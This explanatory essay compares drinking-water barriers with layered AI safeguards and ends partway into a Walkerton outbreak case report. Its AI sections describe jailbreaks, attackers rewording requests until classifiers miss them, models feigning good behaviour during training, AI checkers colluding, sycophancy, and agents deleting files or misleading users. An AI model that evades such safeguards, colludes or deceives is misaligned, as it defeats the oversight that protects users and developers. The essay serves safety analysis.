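# The drinking water multi-barrier approach as a model for layered AI safeguards

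## Barriers in a water supply and safeguards around an AI model

The multi-barrier approach protects drinking water with a series of measures, called barriers, from the source (a lake, river or aquifer) to the tap. Since no barrier is perfect, suppliers try to choose barriers that fail in different ways, so that a fault in one leaves the rest working. According to the Government of Canada's *The Multi-Barrier Approach to Safe Drinking Water*, each barrier may let some contamination through, but together they give greater assurance that the water will stay safe over the long term. New Zealand's water regulator, Taumata Arowai, draws the same lesson in *Multi-barrier approach* from a 2016 outbreak in the town of Havelock North, where *Campylobacter* bacteria in the water supply made more than 8,000 people ill and contributed to four deaths.

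Developers of artificial intelligence also combine several safeguards, here called a stack, on one system, because no known technique reliably prevents the model behind a chatbot from giving a user instructions for a crime or acting in ways its developer never intended. They filter what the model learns from, train it to refuse harmful requests, screen what goes in and comes out, and watch how people use it. Whether water practice is a sound guide for this work depends largely on whether the safeguards in a stack fail separately or together.

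### From catchment to tap

The clearest account of the barriers comes from the Walkerton Inquiry. Ontario appointed Justice Dennis O'Connor to find out why contaminated water had caused a fatal outbreak in the small town of Walkerton in May 2000. He set out five barriers in *A Multi-Barrier Approach to Drinking Water Safety*, a chapter of his 2002 recommendations, and explained how each one works in *The Physical Causes of the Contamination*.

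Drinking water begins as rain on a catchment, the land from which water drains into a river or seeps down to an aquifer. The water can carry manure, sewage and pesticides from that land. Source protection, the first barrier, means choosing a clean source and keeping it clean. Groundwater is usually safer because soil and rock filter out microbes as the water passes through, which may take a very long time. But surface contamination can reach groundwater quickly through cracks and springs, and a well exposed in this way needs as much vigilance as a river. NHMRC's *Preventive measures and multiple barriers*, part of the guidelines of Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, emphasises this first barrier wherever possible and recommends that suppliers fence livestock away from streams, control effluent and take part in planning decisions. Source protection has practical limits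 because farms and towns often have competing claims on the same land.

Treatment comes next. For river or lake water, operators typically add a chemical that makes fine particles clump together (coagulation), let the clumps settle, filter the water and then disinfect it. In North America the usual disinfectant is chlorine. It reacts with microbes, and also with iron, ammonia and organic matter, and whatever these reactions use up is the chlorine demand. What remains is the chlorine residual:

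residual = dose − demand

If an operator adds 1.0 milligram of chlorine per litre and the demand is 0.4, the residual is 0.6, just above the 0.5 that Ontario's rules required after 15 minutes of contact. If sewage then enters the well and raises the demand to 1.0, the residual falls to zero. When the dose is fixed, a falling residual suggests that something new is in the water, and an operator can detect the drop in minutes without identifying the organism.

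Water leaves the plant through the distribution system, the pipes, towers and reservoirs between treatment and the house. Broken mains, construction work and seepage from the surrounding ground can contaminate the water again here. Dead ends in the network let water stand and bacteria grow. Suppliers keep the pipes under pressure, cover their reservoirs and maintain some chlorine throughout. O'Connor thought that a secure system with adequate free chlorine was highly likely to deliver safe water even after an earlier part of the supply had failed.

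Alongside all of this, operators monitor the treatment process, measuring for example the chlorine residual or the turbidity (cloudiness) of the water, and test the finished water. They cannot test for every dangerous organism, so they look for indicator organisms. A positive result for total coliforms, a broad group of bacteria, leads to a further test for fecal contamination. The last barrier is response. Operators can take more samples, flush the mains or raise the chlorine dose, and health authorities can tell people to boil their water. O'Connor's examples of hazards at this stage are all human failures to act promptly or to tell the health authorities and the public.

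Other lists divide the barriers differently. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guide* (2006) counts managerial barriers as well as technical ones. O'Connor left quality management and regulation off his list because he saw them as the means of achieving the five barriers on it.

### Separate failure

Five barriers protect much better than one only if they do not all fail at once. O'Connor therefore asked for processes in series, "each of whose modes of failure is independent of the others". Strictly, independence means that one barrier's failure does not change the probability of another's, which lets engineers multiply the barriers' failure rates together. A page later he stated a looser requirement, that suppliers should select barriers so that one failure "does not result in the failure of all". A supply in which one fault disables three of five barriers would meet the looser requirement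 but not the strict one. The difference matters when people apply the idea to other fields.

He also warned against relying on a single barrier. A supplier with strong disinfection may be tempted to neglect the catchment, and an open reservoir after the plant can contaminate the treated water again. He argued for balanced spending on all five barriers because the cost of any one tends to rise the more a supplier relies on it.

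Barriers that look separate may share a hidden dependence. *Issues in Potable Reuse* (1998), a study by the US National Research Council of adding reclaimed wastewater to drinking supplies, gives sedimentation and filtration as an example. They take place in different tanks, but both depend on correct coagulation beforehand, so bad coagulation disables both at once. A deep intake pipe and disinfection, by contrast, are independent barriers to microbes. As a design test, the Council proposed that a plant should still remove enough of each contaminant when its most effective treatment barrier is out of service.

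Counting barriers can also mislead because each one works on some contaminants and not on others. NHMRC estimates that a sufficient dose of chlorine inactivates all but about one in ten thousand bacteria (a log removal of 4) but does nothing to the parasite *Cryptosporidium* at any dose fit for drinking water. Storing water in a reservoir for some months reduces viruses but doesn't reduce bacteria overall, because birds and small animals add new ones. The National Research Council described a reuse project in San Diego that had many barriers against viruses, so no single breakdown would have let too many through. The plant effectively had only one barrier against nitrate, the ion exchange process, and its failure would probably have pushed nitrate over the target.

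### How the idea spread

The phrase "multiple barriers" originally had a narrower meaning. According to the National Research Council, Velz used it in 1970 for treating wastewater before it enters a river that also supplies drinking water. In 1987 a committee of the American Water Works Association, the water industry's professional body, argued for several barriers to pathogens inside a single treatment plant. The federal Surface Water Treatment Rule effectively made that principle part of American regulation, and EPA describes the 1996 amendments to the Safe Drinking Water Act as a multiple barrier approach reaching from source to tap. Engineers had reason to want more than one barrier because inadequate or interrupted treatment accounted for 41.7 percent of disease outbreaks in American community water systems between 1946 and 1980, and concern was growing about viruses and protozoa that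 resist disinfection.

By 1998 "barrier" had come to cover any process that tends to reduce the risk from waterborne contaminants, including land management and pipe maintenance. Canadian governments published guidance on the approach in 2001, 2002 and 2004. The broad meaning of "barrier" makes people think about farms and chlorine pumps as parts of one system, but it also lets almost any organisation with several precautions say it has multiple barriers. The requirement that barriers fail independently is harder to meet, and checking whether AI safeguards meet it is a way to test the comparison.

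### From training data to user

The AI models discussed here are programs that learn from examples. During pre-training, the first and largest phase, an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts text or other data well. Later phases, called fine-tuning, change how it behaves. The public uses a system that combines the model with an interface, filters and other software. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, surveys the safeguards that developers apply throughout this process.

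In data curation, which takes place before the model exists, developers choose the training data and remove material likely to teach dangerous skills. A model that learns from virology papers, for instance, may be better able to help with harmful biology work, and an image generator that learns from nude photographs can produce sexual images of real people without their consent. Curation is difficult at scale because filters make errors, the text comes in many languages, and the same document may be harmful in one setting and useful in another.

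Safety training changes how a model behaves after its initial training. In the main method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and an algorithm makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Developers add adversarial training, in which they collect jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) and train the model to refuse them. Both methods shape the model's own tendencies, and no separate device enforces them.

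Classifiers are automated systems separate from the main model, and many are AI models themselves. They screen a user's input before the main model receives it, or the output before the user does, and can block what they flag. They need extra computing power, and attackers can design inputs to defeat them.

Developers can monitor a system in use by tracking a user's conversations over time, measuring internal computations, or inspecting the chain of thought, the intermediate text that many models write before an answer. Tracking several conversations can reveal possible misuse even when each question seems innocent alone. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person who asks in one conversation how to reach a car's ignition switch and in another which wires have to touch to start the engine.

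When monitoring finds a problem, the developer can block the answer or reroute the request to a less capable model. It can also close the user's account, which AI companies frequently do when they find criminal activity, or withdraw the model altogether. Withdrawal works only while the model runs on the developer's own servers, because once the weights are published, anyone can keep a copy.

### Layers, holes and borrowed models

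AI researchers call this arrangement defence in depth and illustrate it with the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each protection is a slice of cheese, and the holes are the conditions under which it fails. An accident normally happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that Google DeepMind appeals to defence in depth against misuse and that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) found developers adopting it across training, deployment and monitoring after release. An international group of scientists also used it to organise its research agenda in the Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

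Bengio and colleagues include their own Swiss cheese diagram and compare AI safeguards with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which is fully effective alone. They define defence in depth as layers of *independent* safeguards. O'Connor treated independence as something that suppliers had to establish by careful selection, but the AI definition includes it, so a reader could easily take it as given. Dung and Mai, who do not assume independence, argue that stacking techniques would add no protection if they all failed under exactly the same conditions. Their theoretical review tentatively finds many shared failure modes among AI safety techniques.

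Layering is unlikely to be enough by itself. Bengio and colleagues consider it useful mainly against accidents, malfunctions and malicious use. They expect it to help less with systemic risks such as labour market disruption, where there is no single harmful output for a safeguard to stop.

Defence in depth came to AI from other industries. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) draws on nuclear reactors, computer security, aviation, chemical plants, biosecurity and the design of nuclear weapons, but not drinking water. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses a river as a metaphor. In that paper, "upstream" safety concerns a general model before its application is chosen, and "downstream" safety concerns a system in its place of use, such as a self-driving car on particular roads. No published work seems to develop the comparison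 with water barriers at length, so the mapping below is an argument built from separate sources on water supply and AI.

| Barrier in a water supply | Proposed counterpart for an AI model | Reason for the pairing | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source protection | Data curation | Each keeps a hazard out before processing begins | Whether a text is harmful depends on its context |
| Treatment | Safety training | Each deals with what the first stage let through | Disinfection kills microbes; training may leave dangerous knowledge in place and change only when the model uses it |
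| Secure distribution system | Classifiers on inputs and outputs | Each guards the stretch next to the consumer | People attack classifiers deliberately and can try again |
| Monitoring | Monitoring of the system in use | Each detects failures elsewhere | Contamination uses up chlorine whatever its origin; a user can disguise misuse |
| Response | Blocking, rerouting, account bans, withdrawal | Each limits harm after detection | A developer cannot recall published weights |

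The table rests on two hypotheses, and evidence could overturn either. The first is that each safeguard does the job of the barrier beside it. The second is that safeguards fail as independently of one another as O'Connor wanted barriers to. There are early reasons to doubt the second. In one variant of safety training, an AI model rates answers in place of people, and Dung and Mai note that researchers have built the rating model and the model being trained from the same starting point. A blind spot in that shared starting point could affect both models, much as bad coagulation can weaken several barriers in a water plant at once.

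Pipes and classifiers are the loosest pairing. A classifier on outputs resembles the chlorine residual in the mains, the last active protection before the consumer, but a classifier on inputs could equally belong under treatment. The label matters little as long as one keeps track of what each safeguard can stop, and asking where a hazard enters helps with that.

### Three hazards and where they enter

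Dangerous knowledge enters a model with the training data, much as manure enters a water supply with the source water. Data curation can remove it, and each later safeguard may catch whatever remains. One large difference is that dangerous knowledge in a model usually does harm only when somebody asks for it, whereas a pathogen in drinking water is enough to make somebody ill.

A harmful request arrives with the user, after curation and safety training are over. The closest equivalent in a water supply is contamination that enters through a broken main, downstream of the treatment plant. Curation and safety training can then help only by having left the model with less knowledge to reveal and a tendency to refuse. Classifiers and monitoring act on the request directly. Unlike a main break, which isn't aimed at the point where the chlorine is weakest, a harmful request can come from a determined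 user who looks for weaknesses and may try many wordings before one works.

Some harmful actions originate in the model itself. Bengio and colleagues class these as malfunctions, separate from malicious use. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, might delete files or mislead its user without being asked to. Screening the user's request does not help in such cases, because the request is innocent. Protection has to come from safety training, checks on the model's output, monitoring of its reasoning, or sandboxing, which confines an agent so that its actions cannot affect the outside world.

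Water treatment also has a hazard of this type. O'Connor's table of hazards includes disinfection by-products, chemicals that form when a disinfectant reacts with other matter in the water, and the National Research Council notes that disinfectants may worsen chemical risks while reducing microbial ones. Safety training has comparable side effects. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, and a model trained on their ratings can become sycophantic, praising a user's poor work or giving misleading answers that win approval. In both cases, the measure that guards against one hazard creates another, and more of the same measure will not fix it.

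### Monitoring protects only through a response

Source protection and treatment reduce contamination in the water. Monitoring doesn't, so it protects people only if a person or an automatic device acts on the readings. O'Connor described a 1980 case at Bramham, England, where sewage reached a well and an outbreak affected up to 3,000 people. Tests found coliforms in the treated water, but the staff had no equipment to check the chlorine beyond the dosing pump, and no one discovered until later that the pump was sending the chlorine down the drain. A later article recommended that pumps at such sites shut down automatically when the chlorine residual falls too low.

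How much a response can achieve depends on how quickly it comes. The National Research Council valued large reservoirs in reuse schemes partly because they delay the water, so a flaw in treatment may be discovered before the affected water reaches anyone. A chatbot's answer arrives in seconds, and with millions of users, people cannot review every answer first. An automatic block can stop a harmful answer, while a review the next morning that leads to a closed account comes too late to stop it but may prevent the same user's next attempt.

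O'Connor drew the same distinction in the Walkerton Inquiry's *The Role of the Public Utilities Commission Operators*. He found that a daily manual chlorine reading would almost certainly have revealed the contamination, and he judged that prompt action on it would have made the outbreak much smaller. Preventing the outbreak would have required a continuous monitor at the well that could shut off the pump.

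## Theory: how much protection several barriers give

Engineers measure what a barrier does to a microbe as a log removal, the number of powers of ten by which the barrier lowers the microbe's concentration:

log removal = log₁₀(concentration in ÷ concentration out)

A barrier that lets through one organism in 100 achieves 2 logs of removal, and one that lets through one in 1,000 achieves 3. When water passes through both, one organism in 100,000 (100 × 1,000) survives, which is 5 logs of removal. The surviving fractions multiply along a treatment train (the series of processes in a plant), so their logarithms add.

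Regulators use this sum instead of measuring the total removal. The *Pathogen Control* section of the California Code of Regulations requires a plant that turns sewage directly into drinking water to use processes whose log removals add up to at least 20 for viruses, 14 for the parasite *Giardia* and 15 for *Cryptosporidium*. Nobody could confirm 20 logs by counting viruses in the finished water. The highest norovirus concentration on record in raw sewage is about a billion gene copies per litre, according to *Science-based pathogen treatment requirements for direct potable reuse* (Pecson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2023). After 20 logs of removal, one copy would remain in every hundred billion litres. Engineers therefore have to test each process separately and assume that the log removals add up.

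### Working barriers and broken ones

The addition depends on two assumptions that are easy to confuse. First, when all the barriers are working, the fraction of organisms each one removes must not depend on what the earlier barriers have done. Second, breakdowns must be independent, in the strict sense that O'Connor asked for. A filter and an ultraviolet lamp could satisfy the first assumption whenever they are running and still stop together in a power cut.

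Even when every process is running normally, a series of barriers can remove fewer organisms than expected, because those that survive one process may be the hardiest and so more likely to survive the next. The National Research Council allowed for such effects in its 1998 study by giving each process a conditional distribution, which shows the likely concentration leaving the process for every concentration that might enter it. These distributions require a lot of data. At Water Factory 21, a reclamation project in California, researchers had counted viruses before and after lime treatment but had too few samples to determine whether removal depended on how many viruses arrived.

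Breakdowns can cost far more. Sylvestre, Reynaert and Julian (2023), in *Defining Risk-Based Monitoring Frequencies to Verify the Performance of Water Treatment Barriers*, start from a model in which a barrier either works or has failed:

average fraction passing = (1 − p) × (fraction passing when working) + p × (fraction passing when failed)

Here p is the share of the time that the barrier is down. Suppose a 6-log barrier is down 1% of the time (p = 0.01) and stops nothing while it is down. The average fraction passing is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.01. The barrier therefore averages about 2 logs. Raising its rating to 10 logs would leave the average at about 2, because nearly everything that gets through does so while the barrier is down.

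Two of these barriers in series are rated at 12 logs in total. If their breakdowns are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time (1% × 1%), and the pair averages about 4 logs. If they always break down together, both are down 1% of the time, and the pair averages about 2 logs, the same as one barrier alone. Each barrier has the same rating and downtime in both cases, so testing either one by itself cannot show which case applies.

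Real plants can fall anywhere between these extremes. Reliability engineers describe the cases in between with the beta factor. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) defines it as the probability that, when one channel fails, a common cause disables the others too. If one breakdown in ten disables both barriers, they are down together about 0.1% of the time. Even this fairly rare common cause reduces average protection about tenfold, from 4 logs to about 3.

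The model also gives a reason to divide a given amount of removal among several barriers. One 6-log barrier that is down 1% of the time averages 2 logs. Two independent 3-log barriers, each down 1% of the time, are also rated at 6 logs together but average about 3.9. The National Research Council added that even when one process and two processes have the same average risk, the pair is much less likely to let through a large burst. Bursts matter for microbes because a single exposure can make somebody ill, whereas the risk from a carcinogen that acts over decades depends on the long-term average.

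Sylvestre and colleagues found that simultaneous failures barely affect the average when each barrier's failures are short and independent. How short they must be depends on the barriers, and the two 6-log barriers above would each have to be down for well under a minute a year. If each is down 1% of the time, nearly all the organisms that get through do so while both are down.

### Taking away the strongest barrier

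Under the National Research Council's design test, a plant must still remove enough pathogens when its most effective barrier is out of service. The test doesn't require an estimate of how often anything breaks. The Council illustrated it with four hypothetical pathogens and two treatment trains. For pathogen A, the incoming treated sewage contains ten million organisms per unit of water and the nominal safe level is one. A safety factor of 100 lowers the goal to 0.01, so the train must remove 9 logs. The conventional train, which uses lime, filtration, activated carbon, advanced oxidation, ultraviolet light and chlorine, removes 16 logs. Advanced oxidation, which destroys contaminants with highly reactive molecules, contributes 5 of these. Without it, the train still removes 11 logs, which is 2 more than the plant needs.

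| Logs (rounded by the National Research Council) | Pathogen A | Pathogen B | Pathogen C | Pathogen D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | 9 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Conventional train, everything working | 16 | 17 | 8 | 3 |
| Conventional train, strongest barrier out | 11 | 11 | 5 | 2 |
| Margin | +2 | +2 | −5 | −7 |
| Membrane train, everything working | 22 | 19 | 17 | 13 |
| Membrane train, strongest barrier out | 17 | 13 | 12 | 8 |
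| Margin | +8 | +4 | +2 | −2 |

The conventional train falls 5 logs short against C and 7 logs short against D. Most of the shortfall arises because the train is inadequate against both even when every process is running. Chlorine provides 4 logs of protection against A but none against D, and lime provides none against D either. The membrane train, which replaces lime, filtration and carbon with microfiltration and reverse osmosis, passes the test for C and comes much closer for D. As with nitrate in San Diego, having many barriers does not help against a hazard that few of them remove well. WateReuse's *Critical Control Point Assessment to Quantify Robustness and Reliability* uses "robustness" for the range of contaminants that a train can handle, and treats widening that range as a separate function of multiple barriers.

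The test removes one barrier and leaves the others at full strength, so a plant could pass it and still lose several barriers to one cause, such as bad coagulation. A stricter version would remove each shared dependency in turn, whether a chemical, a power supply or an operator, along with every barrier that relies on it.

Developers could run the same test on an AI stack, one hazard at a time. They might switch off the classifiers and count how many requests for weapons instructions the model still refuses. They would learn little from this about harmful actions that originate in the model itself, which need different safeguards. A single score for the whole stack would hide differences in protection between hazards, just as an average over pathogens A to D would hide the problem with D.

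### How reuse engineers plan for breakdowns

Engineers have worked on this problem most thoroughly in potable reuse, where the incoming water is known to be dangerous. Direct potable reuse also has no lake or aquifer to delay the water between the treatment plant and the drinking supply. Haas and Trussell (1998), in *Frameworks for assessing reliability of multiple, independent barriers in potable water reuse*, observed that hardly anyone had formally specified how reliable such systems should be. They offered two methods, a formal extension of the multiple-barrier concept and a probabilistic analysis, and concluded that both needed much more information on how treatment processes fail and how often they reach a given performance.

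Pecson, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *Reliability of pathogen control in direct potable reuse*, monitored the ozone, carbon, membrane and ultraviolet processes at a full-scale demonstration plant for a year. Because no critical failure affected pathogen removal in that time, they modelled hypothetical ones, with one failure per process per year lasting 15 minutes, 60 minutes, 8 hours or 24 hours. The median annual risk of *Cryptosporidium* infection was 4.9 × 10⁻¹¹ per person without failures and 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ with 24-hour failures, which is still below the American target of one infection per 10,000 people a year. But the risk rose more than 200,000-fold, so almost all of the higher figure comes from assumed failures rather than measured performance.

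A year of clean operation also can't show that processes fail independently. If two processes each failed for one day a year, at random, their failures would overlap about once in 180 years. A plant would have to run for centuries before its operators could tell from its own records whether two processes fail independently or share a modest common cause of failure.

Pecson and colleagues' 2023 proposal turned this kind of modelling into a rule of thumb. California credits a single process with at most 6 logs, and regulations often define "continuous" monitoring as a reading at least every 15 minutes, so a total failure of a 6-log process could go undetected for 15 minutes. If the process works for the other 95 of the day's 96 intervals, the day's risk rises by about 4 logs instead of 6, because averaging over the whole day reduces the effect of the failure by a factor of nearly 100. The paper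 recommends 4 extra logs of treatment to offset this increase. In a harsher simulation, a 6-log process failed for entire days, 1% of the year, and a plant with the 4 extra logs still met the daily risk goal 99% of the time.

California's rule contains a margin of the same size. According to EPA, the state first calculated that treatment had to remove 16 logs of virus, 10 of *Giardia* and 11 of *Cryptosporidium*, and the final requirements of 20, 14 and 15 are each 4 higher. The rule took effect on October 1, 2024, according to the California State Water Resources Control Board's *Direct Potable Reuse Regulations (SBDDW-23-001)* page. A plant built to the minimum would fail the Council's test if one of its processes provided the full 6 logs, because losing that process would leave the plant 2 logs below the basic requirement. Such a plant depends on people or equipment detecting the failure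 quickly, so that treatment during the rest of the day makes up the difference.

Four extra logs cover the loss of one process, but if a common cause disabled two 6-log processes, the plant would lose 12 logs. Pecson and colleagues considered this unlikely because earlier studies had found that serious failures were rare and that each process performed independently of those upstream. The assumption of independence may suit membranes and ultraviolet lamps better than settling and filtration, which share a chemical step. The rule gives some protection by requiring at least four separate processes for each pathogen. According to CWEA's *Regulations 101*, a guide to California's water rules, these must use three distinct mechanisms: membrane separation, ultraviolet disinfection and chemical inactivation. Using different mechanisms makes some common causes less likely, though all three need electricity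 and competent staff.

The more removal operators claim for a barrier, the less time they have to catch a failure. Sylvestre and colleagues calculated that a barrier that fails abruptly can count as 6 logs only if its undetected failures total no more than about 15 seconds a year. Fifteen seconds is roughly half a millionth of a year, and a 6-log barrier may let through only a millionth of the microbes in total. They doubted that current sensors can work that fast. A claim of 4 logs allows about 15 minutes a year. Chemical disinfection gives operators minutes even at 6 logs, because some disinfectant stays in the tank and keeps killing microbes for a while after the dosing pump stops.

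Reynaert, Jahne and Sylvestre (2026), in *Monitoring Frequencies for On-Site Water Reuse*, linked removal targets to monitoring frequency. They modelled buildings that clean water from showers and sinks for use in toilets and washing machines, usually with no operator on site. In a building of 1,000 people with one barrier that fails completely once a year, the fault must be found and dealt with in less than 500 seconds to keep norovirus risk below the target. Beyond a certain delay, no amount of removal during normal operation can compensate, because the failure alone uses up the year's allowed risk. In a household of five, where norovirus is in the water on only about 3% of days, raising the removal target from 6.8 to 7.1 logs allows more than a day to find and deal with the fault, again assuming one failure a year.

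Adding a second barrier allows less frequent checks. With a membrane bioreactor followed by chlorine, daily checks on both are enough for the household even if failures occur monthly, though the system may need up to half a log of extra removal. For 100 people, the bioreactor still needs only a daily check, provided that the chlorine is checked every 100 seconds. These figures are probably optimistic, because Reynaert and colleagues calculated the risk from each barrier's failures while the other was working. They acknowledged that a failed bioreactor would probably make chlorination less effective.

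Water engineers have modelled the length, frequency and size of failures in some detail, but most of their calculations assume that barriers fail independently. The models show how much protection independence adds, but not whether the barriers at a given plant are independent.

### From downtime to missed cases

The downtime model applies directly to a classifier that crashes or that somebody turns off by mistake. But an AI safeguard can also misjudge a case while running normally. For that kind of failure, the useful number is the safeguard's miss rate, the share of dangerous cases it lets through. A safeguard that misses 10% of them achieves a 1-log reduction.

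The usual argument for stacking safeguards multiplies their miss rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the multiplication, with the condition that the layers fail independently, and remarks that everyone recommends layers and "nobody says what a layer is worth". For two safeguards there is an exact answer, which Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write as:

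joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. The product p₁p₂ is the rate at which both safeguards would miss if their misses were independent. The rest of the formula is the covariance, which measures how much more often the two misses coincide than chance would predict. When ρ is 0, the covariance is 0. When the two safeguards miss exactly the same cases, ρ is 1 and the second adds no protection. ρ can be negative if each safeguard tends to catch what the other misses.

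If two safeguards each miss 10%, the product of their miss rates is 0.01 and the square-root term is 0.09. At ρ = 0, they miss 1% together. At ρ = 0.43, the median that Yang measured between pairs of AI judges, they miss 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.09 = 0.0487, or about 4.9%. The second safeguard then cuts misses roughly in half instead of to a tenth, and the pair provides about 1.3 logs of reduction instead of 2.

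| Correlation ρ | Joint miss rate, each missing 10% | Joint miss rate, each missing 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.43 | 4.9% | 0.44% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

Correlation raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the safeguards are better. At ρ = 0.43, the joint miss rate is about five times the independent figure when each safeguard misses 10%, and about 44 times when each misses 1%. As the miss rates fall, their product shrinks much faster than the covariance, and for two equally good safeguards the joint miss rate approaches ρ times the miss rate of one. The correlation then has the same role as the beta factor for broken pumps. A developer who improves both safeguards without making them more different gets much less protection than multiplying the miss rates would suggest.

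Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the formula applies to two safeguards judging the same input side by side. Deployed safeguards often run in sequence, and one that rewrites a prompt changes the next one's input. Also, ρ can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. Suppose one safeguard misses 1% of cases and another misses 20%, including every case the first one misses. The second is useless as a backup, yet ρ is only 0.20. Because ρ can be this low despite complete overlap, reports should always give the joint miss rate beside it. With three or more safeguards, correlations between pairs no longer determine the joint miss rate.

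Two safeguards can miss the same request without any common cause of the kind that stops two pumps. Suppose that 10% of dangerous requests are hard to recognise, and that each safeguard misses 64% of those but only 4% of the rest. Each then misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, 4.2% of dangerous requests get past both safeguards, about four times the 1% predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates. As Yang notes, difficulty alone can make independently built components fail at the same time. Similarly, in the Council's example, the barriers in the conventional train don't disturb one another, but pathogen D is hard for all of them. A common cause calls for separating the safeguards, but shared difficulty calls for a safeguard that can easily recognise the hard cases.

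Every miss rate also depends on the mix of cases, which an attacker can change. If two safeguards both miss the same 1% of ordinary harmful requests, an attacker who discovers what those requests have in common can send only requests like them. Yang therefore treats joint miss rates from fixed sets of cases as descriptions of those cases, not as guarantees against the worst case. Joint failures are still easier to measure for AI developers than for water engineers, because developers can run the same thousand cases through every safeguard in an afternoon and count how many get past them all, without waiting for two rare breakdowns to coincide.

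### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai wrote before most such counting had been done, and reasoned instead about what could make each technique fail. They first compare one technique that fails with probability 1% to ten techniques that each fail with probability 10%. The single technique leaves a 1% risk. If the ten techniques fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, the chance is 10%, and the single technique is safer.

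Correlation far short of perfect is enough to spoil the result. Suppose each of the ten techniques fails 10% of the time, and a tenth of those failures come from one condition that defeats all ten. All ten then fail together at least 1% of the time, which is no better than a single technique with a 1% failure rate. Any reduction beyond the first factor of ten, and therefore the one-in-ten-billion figure, depends on there being no such condition.

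Dung and Mai looked for conditions of this kind. They chose seven techniques for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, and seven failure modes, by which they mean conditions that give a technique a non-negligible chance of failing:

- The technique costs so much money or performance that developers won't use it.
- AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
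- Models start early in training to feign good behaviour.
- AI systems that are supposed to check one another collude.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas (emergent misalignment).
- Judging an answer turns out to be about as hard as producing it.
- A model that behaved well in training generalises dangerously to new situations.

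| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which Dung and Mai expect it to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate the model's answers | Capability jumps, feigned behaviour, emergent misalignment, hard judging, dangerous generalisation |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI model does the rating | The same five, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which is meant to outgrow the supervisor's errors | The same five, and collusion |
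| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | Capability jumps, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard judging, dangerous generalisation; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find internal patterns that match concepts such as honesty, and alter them | Feigned behaviour, dangerous generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | Cost; capability jumps and collusion unclear |
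| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and a new model learns from the combined work | Cost, dangerous generalisation |

The three techniques that are easiest to adopt share five of the seven failure modes. Dung and Mai attribute this to all three using feedback to adjust a model after pre-training. Six of the seven techniques are vulnerable to dangerous generalisation. The exception is Scientist AI, but its systems would probably be much less capable than ordinary ones for the foreseeable future. The most promising pair is debate with representation engineering. Debate may expose a model that feigns good behaviour, which representation engineering could miss, and representation engineering withstands most of the failure modes that defeat debate. Dangerous generalisation could still defeat both, and nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable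 general system.

They conclude from this that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual failure modes to a more reliable one that shares its failure modes with the others. The correlation formula supports this advice. If two safeguards each miss 10% of cases and their failures have a correlation of 0.43, together they miss 4.9%. Replacing the second with one that misses 30% of cases, independently of the first, lowers the combined miss rate to 3%.

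Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it is weak evidence that real safeguards fail together, because they took no measurements. A failure mode requires only a non-negligible chance of failure, so two techniques can share one and still fail on different occasions. Their yes-or-no table therefore does not show that failures are correlated. They also deliberately chose failure modes likely to affect many techniques and left out those specific to one, which favours overlap. Some of the ratings are unsettled too. In their summary table, they rate iterated amplification as not prone to feigned behaviour or collusion, but in their discussion they say it may be prone to both.

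The analysis covers only part of a whole stack. All seven techniques try to make the model itself safe through its training or design, so most of them belong in the same row as safety training in the comparison with water barriers. Dung and Mai leave out monitoring and other measures that reduce harm from an imperfect model, but they consider these promising additions because they work so differently. The weaknesses shared by several ways of training a model are a reason not to count them as several barriers. The analysis does not show whether a classifier outside the model misses the same cases as the training inside it, which researchers can learn only by testing both on the same cases.

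## Case report: Walkerton, Ontario, 2000

Calculations of how well several barriers protect people mostly assume that the barriers fail independently. In Walkerton, an Ontario town of 4,800 people surrounded by farms, all the barriers failed within about ten days in May 2000. O'Connor's *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry* (2002) found that contaminated tap water killed seven people and made more than 2,300 ill. Twenty-seven of them developed hemolytic uremic syndrome, a complication that can cause acute kidney failure and is most likely in young children and the elderly. Two bacteria common in cattle, *E. coli* O157:H7 and *Campylobacter jejuni*, caused nearly all the illness.

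The Walkerton Public Utilities Commission ran the town's water supply, with Stan Koebel as general manager and his brother Frank as foreman. The town had three wells, numbered 5, 6 and 7, and chlorine was the only treatment. Elected commissioners supervised the utility, and the provincial Ministry of the Environment approved and inspected the system. The local health unit could warn people to boil their water.

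### The well and the farm

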